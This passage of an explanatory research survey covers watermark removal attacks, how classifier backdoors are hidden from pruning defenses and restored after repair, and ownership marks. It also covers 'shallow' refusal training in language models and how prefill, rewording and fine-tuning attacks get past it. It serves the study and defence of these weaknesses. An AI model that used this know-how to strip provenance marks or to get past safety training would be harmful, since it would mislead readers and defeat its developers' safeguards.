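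But SIR doesn't fully protect the word that was changed, because a synonym may have a different bias from the original. Schäfer and colleagues' own scheme, DEW, also considers each candidate word's meaning. It represents the context and the candidate as lists of numbers, scrambles both with the secret key, and sets the bias according to how closely the scrambled lists align. Words with similar meanings get similar biases, so replacing "big" with "large" will probably preserve much of the evidence. Translation can also preserve much of it if the representation covers both languages.

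In their tests, DEW had the highest detection rates after translation and was competitive after paraphrasing. Its text quality was competitive only at the lower watermark strength. Another semantic scheme, k-SemStamp, works on whole sentences, generating candidates until the meaning of one falls in a permitted region. It took about twelve times as long as DEW to generate a text, and at 2.1% of sentence positions it found no permitted candidate in 100 attempts and used the last one.

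DEW still depends on unpredictable tokens, because it adds a bias to the model's scores, and the bias has little effect on a word the model already rates as very likely. But removing the mark takes a different kind of edit, one that moves the text further from its original meaning. This is a form of entanglement, which current semantic schemes achieve only partly. Of the seven watermarks Cheng and colleagues tested, SIR held up best against ordinary rephrasing, which removed it from 59% of texts, but their strongest attack still succeeded on 98.8%.

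### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

Other schemes are designed to avoid distorting the text at all. Suppose a model gives "big" and "large" equal probability as the next word. The software can choose between them using a secret bit that looks random. Each word still appears half the time, but the key holder can check whether the choices follow the secret bits. If the model gives "big" a 99% probability, the software must still choose "big" 99% of the time, so the secret bit can only rarely affect the choice.

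These schemes therefore avoid the loss of text quality but still depend on entropy. Their watermarks don't necessarily survive editing any better. DiPmark, one of the seven schemes that Cheng and colleagues tested, is designed to preserve the model's probabilities, but simple synonym substitution defeated it for 99.6% of texts.

Code-based watermarks are meant to survive more errors. They use an error-correcting code, which adds enough repetition to a message that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols are wrong. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded message also looks random to anyone without the key. The software steers the model's random choices to match this message wherever it can without changing their probabilities. Predictable tokens often don't match, and the code treats these mismatches and any later edits as errors.

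Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, explain that earlier code-based schemes needed many highly unpredictable tokens. The required entropy grew with vocabulary size unless the designer made strong assumptions about how the model distributes its words. Their scheme needs only a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long passage to have one bit of entropy, about as much uncertainty as a fair coin toss. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, the watermark is undetectable without the key and survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens.

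In Mazor and colleagues' model, the attacker can decide in advance what might replace each word, but which positions change is random. The guarantee therefore covers someone who replaces words with synonyms throughout a text, but not someone who picks out the unpredictable ones. Another of their constructions lets the attacker choose the edits, but it tolerates only a very small fraction of them and relies on a different assumption.

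They also give a simple reason why no scheme can do much better on such text. If an output consists entirely of fair coin tosses, each recorded as "Zero" or "One", an attacker who may change half the tokens can turn it into any of about half of all possible sequences of that length. If the detector misses even one of those sequences, the attacker can remove the mark. Otherwise, the detector flags at least half of all possible sequences and is useless. Spreading the signal evenly over every token wouldn't help, because in this example it is already spread evenly.

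### An attacker who doesn't look for the mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a broader argument of this kind. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can tell whether a text is still a good response to the prompt.
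2. The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a series of such changes can reach a wide range of other good responses.

A useful detector must avoid flagging nearly all unmarked text, including good answers to the same prompt, so marked texts can make up only a small share of the good answers. If an attacker can keep changing a marked answer, while keeping it good, until it has little to do with the original, the result will almost certainly be unmarked. This is true wherever the watermark sits, so neither hiding its placement nor spreading it over more words solves the problem.

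The proof leaves designers two ways to resist. One is to make its assumptions harder to meet, but Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to meet as models improve. Judging and adjusting an answer may be easier than writing an equally good one, so an attacker could manage with a weaker model than the one that produced the text. In a related point about paraphrasing, Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that an attacker who already had an equally strong unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one.

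The other way is to make removal harder. Zhang and colleagues used an attack based on their argument to remove three text watermarks, including the green list, with only minor loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues object that this attack takes a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. A student who needs any good essay on a topic may not mind a change in meaning, but someone trying to pass off one particular text as human work might.

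### Whether European rules require several marks

A provider could use more than one mark in case any single one fails. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to make their output detectable by machine. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can comply. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Commission, the underlying obligations began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December.

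Under the code, images, audio, video and text inside a file that can carry metadata should have at least two layers of marking, including a digitally signed record in the metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The two layers have different weaknesses. For example, a screenshot of an image loses the metadata but may keep the watermark.

Under the code, ordinary text needs only one layer of marking, a watermark, on the grounds that free-form text can't carry metadata. The watermark is required for passages longer than 200 tokens, although according to the code it may be less reliable there than in very long texts. In the green-list example, a 200-token text scored 4.3, and a text half as long with the same mix would score only 3.0. The drafters also considered quality when they chose the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva,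 who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

Providers can also keep a record of their output and compare suspicious texts with it. This check doesn't depend on particular words carrying a signal, although heavy rewording would also make a match harder to find. Under the code, these records are optional, partly because they raise privacy issues, and they can't replace marking.

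Anthropic was among the first large developers to explain how it would comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that the company says its text watermark survives copying and light editing. Those are much weaker tests than the deliberate rewording in these experiments.

The code allows companies to restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, while the results are less reliable than for other media. Restricting access makes it harder for attackers to test whether they have removed a mark, but it also leaves ordinary readers unable to check a text. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on 2 December that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson,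 who while at OpenAI designed one of the seven watermarks that Cheng and colleagues tested, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

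## Backdoor defenses and ownership marks that depend on a few neurons

Someone who supplies a model, or some of its training data, can plant a backdoor in it, such as one that makes the model misread any road sign with a certain sticker. Here the defender has to find what the attacker has hidden. But the attacker, like a developer adding a safeguard, has to keep the model working well on ordinary inputs, because a customer will reject one that doesn't. One way to do this is again to use parts of the model that ordinary inputs don't need.

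Most experiments on these defenses and marks use small classifiers, which sort pictures or sounds into fixed classes. A backdoor's success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it works.

### Removing idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested defenses against three backdoors. In a face-recognition model, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses that made the model identify the wearer as a particular person. In a model that recognises spoken digits it was a noise pattern, and in a traffic-sign model it was a Post-it note on the sign. Their defense has three steps:

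1. The defender runs ordinary inputs through the model and records the average activity of each neuron in one late layer.
2. The defender removes neurons from that layer, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
3. The defender fine-tunes the remaining model on ordinary inputs, which can restore some of the lost accuracy.

Pruning can remove a backdoor without the defender knowing the trigger if the backdoor sits in neurons that output zero on nearly all ordinary inputs. The defender first removes neurons that neither ordinary nor triggered inputs activate, then neurons that only the trigger activates, which disables the backdoor. Accuracy starts to fall only when the defender removes neurons needed for ordinary inputs.

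In the three models, the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, while accuracy stayed close to its original level. With a limit of 4% on the loss of accuracy, pruning alone cut the success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning afterwards improved these results:

| | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
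|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Accuracy, no defense** | 97.8% | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| **Accuracy, fine-pruning** | 97.8% | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| **Backdoor success, no defense** | 100% | 77.0% | 99.1% |
| **Backdoor success, fine-tuning only** | 0% | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| **Backdoor success, fine-pruning** | 0% | 2.0% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign backdoor is harder to defeat by this measure because any wrong label counts as a success.

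Fine-tuning without pruning left the traffic-sign backdoor almost intact. Suppose a neuron's output $a$ reaches the next layer through a weight $w$. Fine-tuning changes $w$ in proportion to $a$ times the error it is correcting. If $a$ is zero on every ordinary input, $w$ never changes. For the same reason, further training on ordinary requests would never reverse the weight change that the developer made in the first section's toy layer without affecting ordinary outputs. Pruning can therefore easily remove a backdoor in idle neurons, but ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to remove it by accident.

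### Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary inputs

Liu and colleagues also built backdoors meant to survive pruning by making ordinary and triggered inputs activate the same few neurons. In the face model, about 84% of the layer's neurons stayed inactive for both kinds of input, and pruning reduced accuracy to below 23% before it weakened the backdoor. In the speech model, cutting the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier backdoor.

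Pruning failed against these backdoors, which were small but not separable. This suggests that pruning worked on the earlier ones because they were separable, not because they were small.

Sharing neurons should make a backdoor easier to remove, because fine-tuning on ordinary inputs then changes the weights it uses, but the results only partly support this. Fine-tuning alone reduced the shared traffic-sign backdoor from 90% to 42%, but it left the shared speech backdoor at 52%, compared with 44% for the original. Fine-pruning still reduced the shared backdoors to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

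Liu and colleagues treat the choice of defense as a game in which the defender's score is the model's accuracy minus the backdoor's success rate. For speech, fine-pruning scores 0.97 against the original backdoor and 0.99 against the shared one, while fine-tuning scores 0.56 and 0.47. Fine-pruning is the better choice against either backdoor, so randomising between the two defenses would not help the defender, although it did in the game between Alice and Eve.

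An attacker can also hide a backdoor by making the model's internal activity on triggered inputs resemble its activity on clean ones. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, did this with a training penalty that applied whenever a second network could tell the two kinds of activity apart. They then tried a pruning method that compares each neuron's average activity with and without the trigger, the same subtraction of averages described in the first section. Although they gave the defender the exact trigger, pruning a ten-class image classifier removed the backdoor completely only after accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

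The same concealment defeated two defenses that filter suspicious examples out of the training data before retraining. On that picture task, an ordinary backdoor worked less than 2% of the time after filtering and retraining, but the concealed one worked more than 96% of the time.

However, some ordinary backdoors could not be cleanly separated from the rest of the model. In one of Tan and Shokri's setups, pruning fully removed an unconcealed backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%, and in two others it failed. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) give a possible reason in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. They removed filters (groups of weights that each produce one output of a layer) and measured how much worse the model did on clean and on triggered inputs. Some filters mattered for both, even though no one had designed the backdoors to overlap with ordinary classification. An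 attacker can therefore plant a backdoor that barely lowers accuracy but is hard to prune without lowering it substantially.

### Spreading a backdoor across the model

Concealed backdoors may still depend on a few neurons. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published backdoor attacks against 17 defenses in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger to an input. Even backdoors that were hard to spot in the input or activations caused unusually large changes in a few neurons. On a standard dataset of small images, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one defense that prunes or fine-tunes the model.

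Xu and colleagues then built a backdoor called Grond. During training, they repeatedly weakened the neurons most likely to carry the backdoor, so that it spread over the whole model. On the same pictures, four pruning defenses left three versions of Grond working on 87% to 93% of triggered inputs on average. The defenses lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but they stopped before the backdoor was gone, so this drop doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing it. Five fine-tuning defenses did only slightly better on average, leaving it working on 85% to 93% of triggered inputs.

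Fine-pruning was the weakest of the four pruning defenses in these tests. Even BadNets, the early attack behind Liu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor, still worked 72% of the time after fine-pruning, so its 2018 success didn't carry over to every model.

Spreading the backdoor seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Before any defense, the models with Grond had an accuracy of 93.4% to 94.4%, similar to most of the other backdoored models. Spreading may not explain all of Grond's resistance to removal, because its trigger also resembles features of the class that the attacker wants the model to choose. Better evidence for the effect of spreading is that adding this step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove too.

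### Repairs that are easy to reverse

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored image classifiers with five leading methods, then briefly retrained them on 1,000 images. A few of these images contained the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor.

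All the repaired models quickly regained the backdoor. Two of the best defenses, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, had brought its success rate close to zero, but the rate rose again to about 82% and 85% on average. Models that had never had a backdoor didn't acquire one from the same training, so the repaired models must have kept something of the original backdoor.

Models also stayed safe when Min and colleagues repaired them using the real trigger paired with correct labels. A defender would rarely have the real trigger, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible.

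An attacker may not even need to change the repaired model. Min and colleagues made small alterations to triggered images that raised the backdoor's success rate by 66 percentage points on average. The same alterations had little effect on models that had never had a backdoor, so they weren't just a general way to fool classifiers. They had an average success rate of 32% on models repaired by other methods. However, the researchers used a retrained copy of the model, in which the backdoor was active again, to find the alterations, so the attack takes more than query access.

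To see why the repairs were fragile, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. If $W_0$ is the backdoored model and $W_1$ the repaired one, the mixtures are

$$(1-t)W_0 + tW_1, \quad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

After the usual repairs, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% when the backdoored model made up more than half of a mixture with the repaired one. After a repair that used the real trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% there, and the backdoor remained weak until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. The usual repairs had stopped as soon as the backdoor no longer worked, before moving the model far enough from the backdoored one.

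Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, calculates each training step at a point partway back towards the backdoored model. If $W$ is the current model and $\rho$ the distance to step back, the method reduces the training loss at

$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}$$

and applies the resulting change to $W$. Suppose a backdoor depends on a single weight, which starts at 10, and works whenever that weight is above 6. An ordinary repair might stop at 5.5, and a nudge of just over 0.5 would undo it. With $\rho = 2$, training continues until the backdoor would fail even with 2 added to the weight, so the weight ends up at 4 or less.

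Since the defender doesn't have the real trigger, the method uses an estimate reconstructed from the model. In the main test, on pictures from ten classes, the backdoor's success rate was 2.2% after the repair and 4.6% after the attacker's extra training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, the rates were 1.6% and 7.5%, and the success rate of one of the three backdoors returned to 14%.

The stronger repair lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% on the first set and from 73.1% to 68.2% on the second. Here too, making the repair harder to reverse by increasing $\rho$ lowers accuracy slightly.

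### Backdoors as proof of ownership

A backdoor can also be a safeguard, because it can help a company that sells or publishes a model prove later that someone else's model is a copy. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, chose 100 abstract images, gave each a random label, such as "automobile", and trained the model to reproduce those labels. The owner can test a suspect model by sending it the images, without access to its weights. An unrelated model will get few of the labels right.

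The mark barely affected accuracy. In the ten-class test, an unmarked model had 93.4% accuracy, and a model trained with the mark from the start had 93.8%. In a 100-class test, the figures were 74.0% and 73.7%. The marked models reproduced all 100 secret labels, while the unmarked ones matched 7% and 1% of them, respectively.

Adi and colleagues assumed that a thief could fine-tune the model for as long as the original training, with as much data. Marks trained in from the start survived four kinds of fine-tuning nearly intact. Marks added to a finished model were less durable, and one kind of fine-tuning greatly weakened them in the 100-class test.

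Pruning may threaten these marks more than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can leave idle neurons unchanged. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) examined a small network that recognised handwritten digits and carried a similar mark. The marked images activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and mostly different ones. A thief with the weights could look for such neurons as Liu and colleagues looked for backdoors.

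These marks also depend on secrecy. To show that the images were chosen in advance, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the images and labels without revealing them. If the owner reveals them to prove a claim, anyone who sees them can retrain a stolen model to give different answers on those images. Adi and colleagues therefore also outline a way to prove ownership without revealing them.

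### Why a copied model can lose its mark

In model extraction, a thief without the weights sends ordinary inputs to the model and trains a new model on its answers. The thief never sends the secret images, so the new model is never trained on the labels that go with them. Jia and colleagues argue that because a mark has little to do with the model's main task, it has little effect on accuracy but is also easy to remove.

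They illustrate this with a model that receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. The model computes

$$s = x_1 + 2\max(0, x_2) - \max(0, x_2 + 2) + 1$$

and answers "yes" if $s$ is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as it should. When $x_2 = -1$ it simplifies to $x_1$, and the model says "yes".

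A thief who asks only about ordinary inputs might end up with

$$s = 0.96\,x_1 + 1.08\max(0, x_2) - 1.$$

The copy is nearly as accurate on ordinary inputs. But when $x_2 = -1$, the result is at most −0.04, so the copy answers "no" and the mark is gone.

The term $\max(0, x_2 + 2)$ carries the mark and is also active on every ordinary input. Sharing a neuron with the main task is therefore not enough to protect a mark from this kind of copying. For the mark to survive, the model's answers to ordinary inputs must also contain information about how to respond to marked ones.

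### Entangling the mark with the main task

Jia and colleagues try to achieve this by making the model represent marked inputs in much the same way as ordinary ones. For example, they might add a small white square to pictures of one item of clothing and train the model to assign them to another class. Ordinary training on these pictures produces separate clusters of activations for the marked pictures and the genuine members of the second class, while their method mixes the clusters.

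The method uses a measure of how separate two groups of activations are. If $h_i$ is the activation for picture $i$ and $g_i$ its group, marked or genuine, then

$$D = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|h_i - h_k\|^2/T}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, and $T$ determines how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of a picture's neighbours that belong to its own group. If the groups are far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and $D$ is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and $D$ is about 0.69.

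The training loss subtracts this measure at every layer:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \kappa \sum_{\text{layers}} D.$$

Training minimises the loss, so a positive $\kappa$ rewards mixing. A larger $\kappa$ makes the mark more durable but increases the risk to accuracy. $\kappa$ is zero on batches that contain only ordinary data.

Jia and colleagues compared this with an ordinary backdoor mark by extracting copies of models with each mark. They gave the thief the original training inputs but not the labels. The survival rates measure how often the copy still gave the owner's chosen answer, minus how often an unmarked model would give it by chance.

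| | Accuracy lost by entangling (points) | Ordinary mark surviving | Entangled mark surviving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Handwritten digits** | 0.1 | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| **Clothing** | 0.2 | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| **Spoken words** | 0.6 | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| **Clothing, deeper network** | 3.3 | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| **Pictures, 10 classes** | 0.4 | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| **Pictures, 100 classes** | 0.3 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

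On average, the entangled marks survived 38% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary ones, and lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points. Even at the lowest survival rate, the owner could identify a copy with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries. But the marks survived best on the easiest tasks, and Jia and colleagues say the method needs more work before it suits larger datasets. It also requires training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

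Pruning the copies helped the thief much less than it had against simple backdoors. Removing enough inactive neurons to bring the entangled mark's survival below 20% lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Fine-pruning did less damage, but the mark's survival was still about 20% at the point where removing more neurons would harm the copy.

Like the spread-out image watermark of Cox and colleagues, this mark combines entanglement with a secret. A thief who knows the trigger and the settings can remove it completely. Jia and colleagues also tested a thief who knew everything except which two classes the mark connected. On clothing images, guessing the right pair cut the mark's survival from 49% to 6%, while a wrong guess cut it only to 23%. With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and the thief has to train a new copy to try each one, which soon costs more than the stolen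 model is worth.

A thief who offers the copy as an online service could instead try to detect the owner's test queries and answer them at random. Two standard detectors caught more than 90% of these queries, but they also flagged enough ordinary inputs to lower the copy's accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

### Trapdoors that attackers are meant to find

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) plant backdoors in a model to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. Attackers usually find these alterations with a search that follows the model's gradients. The planted backdoor, or trapdoor, gives this search an easier solution than the model's natural weaknesses do. The resulting inputs produce activations similar to the trapdoor's, so a detector can flag them. Against attackers unaware of the defense, the detector caught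 more than 94% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary inputs.

An attacker who knows how the defense works can avoid the activations that make these attacks easy to detect. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini searched for alterations that fooled the model while producing activations unlike the trapdoor's. With alterations no larger than the defense was meant to handle, detection fell to 0%, even at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary inputs. Keeping the trapdoor's activation pattern secret didn't help, because Carlini could estimate it by averaging the activations that ordinary attacks produced. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers, but Carlini did not test these changes. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later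 reported evading a version that ignores a random sample of neurons, and the designers of the defense confirmed the result.

*Training with Honeypots* (2026) applies the idea of bait to language models, including Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B. The bait is a decoy answer that looks harmful but is meant to have little practical use, so that an attacker who gets past refusal receives only the decoy. Decoys must resemble real harmful answers closely enough to influence what happens under attack, but more realistic decoys may also contain more real help. Automatic judges also rated more realistic decoys as more harmful, so an attack success rate based on such judges could count a decoy as a successful attack.

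## Safety training that acts mainly on the first words of an answer

A chatbot begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. A base model will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Developers then train it to act as an assistant and refuse such requests, and researchers call the result an aligned model. Refusal training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer, much as a text watermark acts mainly on the least predictable ones.

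In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "shallow safety alignment" and argued that it explains why several known ways of getting past a model's refusals work.

### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and compared how an aligned model and its base model would predict each token. If $p(v)$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, given the request and the answer so far, the difference between the two models at that position is

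$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the models agree. Suppose the aligned model gives a 95% chance to a word of refusal and the base model gives it 10%. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.0. If the aligned model gives a word later in the answer a 60% chance and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence is only 0.005.

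For both Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in a newer Llama model, from about 1.8 to about 0.5. These comparisons also include other effects of chat training, such as the habit of opening with a polite phrase, so some of the early difference may be unrelated to safety.

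In a second, more direct test, the researchers started the base models' answers with a refusal. Without a supplied opening, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, without a supplied opening, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Other refusal openings reduced the base models' rates less, to between about 3% and 16%.

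The base models had no safety training, but their training data contained a great deal of text in which an apology precedes a refusal. Safety training therefore has to do little more than make the apology likely. The aligned Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### Once an answer has begun to comply

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.9 in the base model, so the answer has a 45% chance. Safety training could reduce the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The chance of the harmful answer then falls to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in any ordinary test. But if the first token is already in place, the model still completes the answer 90% of the time.

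Real models behave somewhat like this. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written, the aligned Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and when 40 tokens were written, it did so in 57%. Anyone who runs an open model can control how its answers begin. Some hosted services have also allowed this, and Qi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude as an example in 2024. Attackers without that control can exploit the same weakness by changing the request to make a compliant opening more likely, or by sampling answers until one happens to begin that way.

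An attacker doesn't have to search for this safeguard, because it is always at the start of the answer. Getting past it also leaves the model's other abilities intact, because the attacker doesn't change the weights. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that all the major open-weight models tested were still vulnerable, although some reasoning models resisted generic versions of the attack.

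### Why training settles on the opening

Safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer partly because of the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalised for what would come next.

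The training loss also contributes to this focus on the first words. For each token of a sample refusal, training reduces the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The model computes $p$ from a score for each token, and the loss changes with the target token's score at a rate of $-(1-p)$, so the error signal has size $1-p$. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, the signal is 0.9. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot fulfill your", the signal is 0.02, so the signal for the first word is 45 times as large.

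Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. Their term "autoregressive consistency" refers to a model's tendency to carry on in whatever way an answer has begun. The theorem assumes that:

1. after some position in the answer, the base model is nearly certain of each next token, giving it a probability above $1-\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$;
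2. the model's scores and probabilities respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, within fixed limits;
3. training takes a fixed number of sufficiently small steps.

Under these conditions, the training signal from each late token is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ at the start of training and stays small throughout, so the final model's late predictions remain close to the base model's. The result applies to training on sample refusals and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model a safe and an unsafe answer to each request and makes the safe one relatively more likely. DPO lowers the probability of the later words of the unsafe answer, but a harmful word with a probability of 0.98 again gives a signal of only 0.02.

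Real models meet the first assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off well below 1. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, because the same thing can be said in many ways. But at 0.5 the error signal is also 0.5, which is more than half the signal from the opening word in the example. At that level, the theorem's bound is too loose to rule anything out. The theorem describes a real tendency but doesn't establish how much of the observed pattern it explains.

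Bach and colleagues also blame weak training signals late in the answer, but they explain the weakness differently. They argue that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many positions, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context.

Diffusion language models fill in a whole answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right, so they offer a partial check on whether that order is why refusals concentrate at the start. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) still found their refusals concentrated in the first 8% of passes and the first 2% to 8% of positions. However, it detected refusals by their stock opening phrases, which would normally appear at the beginning anyway.

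In all of these explanations, training stops at the opening because changing the opening is enough to satisfy the objective, not because a developer limits the safeguard to preserve quality. Changing only the opening may also preserve quality, and penalties for drifting from the original model may strengthen the concentration there, since changing a few tokens adds little to the penalty. But if quality were the main reason for the placement, extending the safeguard further into the answer should reduce quality substantially.

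### Training on answers that recover

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training on the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they inserted the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. The resulting text is incoherent, but the error signal is strong because a model in the middle of a harmful answer assigns almost no probability to a refusal. To preserve quality, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers.

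| Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied** | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| **First 40 tokens supplied** | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| **Optimised text added to the request** | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| **Varied sampling settings** | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining lowered answer quality slightly. In a standard test that compares a model's answers with an older model's, judges preferred the original Llama 2's answers 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's 49.5%.

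The protection fades further into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a version of Gemma 2 with this kind of training would continue answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused in 47% to 61% of cases across four sets of requests. The ordinary model refused in at most 1.3%, but the trained model did much better closer to the opening. The training also did little against attacks that reword the request, one of which succeeded against 94% of requests, compared with 92% before. On Llama 2 the training helped more, but the model also wrongly refused more harmless requests.

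*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) extends recovery training to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, the researchers begin the model's reasoning with unsafe thoughts about a harmful request or excessive caution about a harmless one. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides that start. The researchers include harmless requests to keep the model from learning to always refuse.

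### Guarding the opening during fine-tuning

If a few tokens carry most of the safeguard, a developer could also leave it where it is and protect those tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method for companies that let customers adapt a model. It multiplies the training signal at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (q_t/p_t)^{\beta_t}},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the original aligned model gives to the target token, $q_t$ is the current model's probability, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the constraint is. At the start $q_t = p_t$, so $w_t = 1$ and training proceeds normally. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With $\beta_t = 2$, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, the signal falls to 2% of its normal strength. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, their setting for everything after the fifth token, it stays at 89%.

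Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the constraint, the rate rose only to 4.6%. The constraint did worst against a backdoor attack, where the rate was 10.9% instead of 90.9%. It had little effect on legitimate fine-tuning for two of three tasks, summarising conversations and writing database queries, where scores fell by less than two points. On school mathematics, Llama 2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%, though Gemma's score did not fall.

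This method strengthens the safeguard but leaves it concentrated in the first words of an answer. It works only while the provider controls the training, because someone with the weights can fine-tune without the constraint. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) also describes a fine-tuning attack that keeps the opening refusal but changes what follows, so an answer that starts with a refusal can still be unsafe.

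### Deepening the effect without recovery examples

Other methods extend the safeguard further into the answer without teaching the model to recover from any particular beginning. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) reorder DPO's training examples. Before training, they have the model answer each request, and they count a pair of examples as easy if the model's answer resembles the safe example more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages from easy to hard, and each stage penalises drift only from the model that the previous stage produced.

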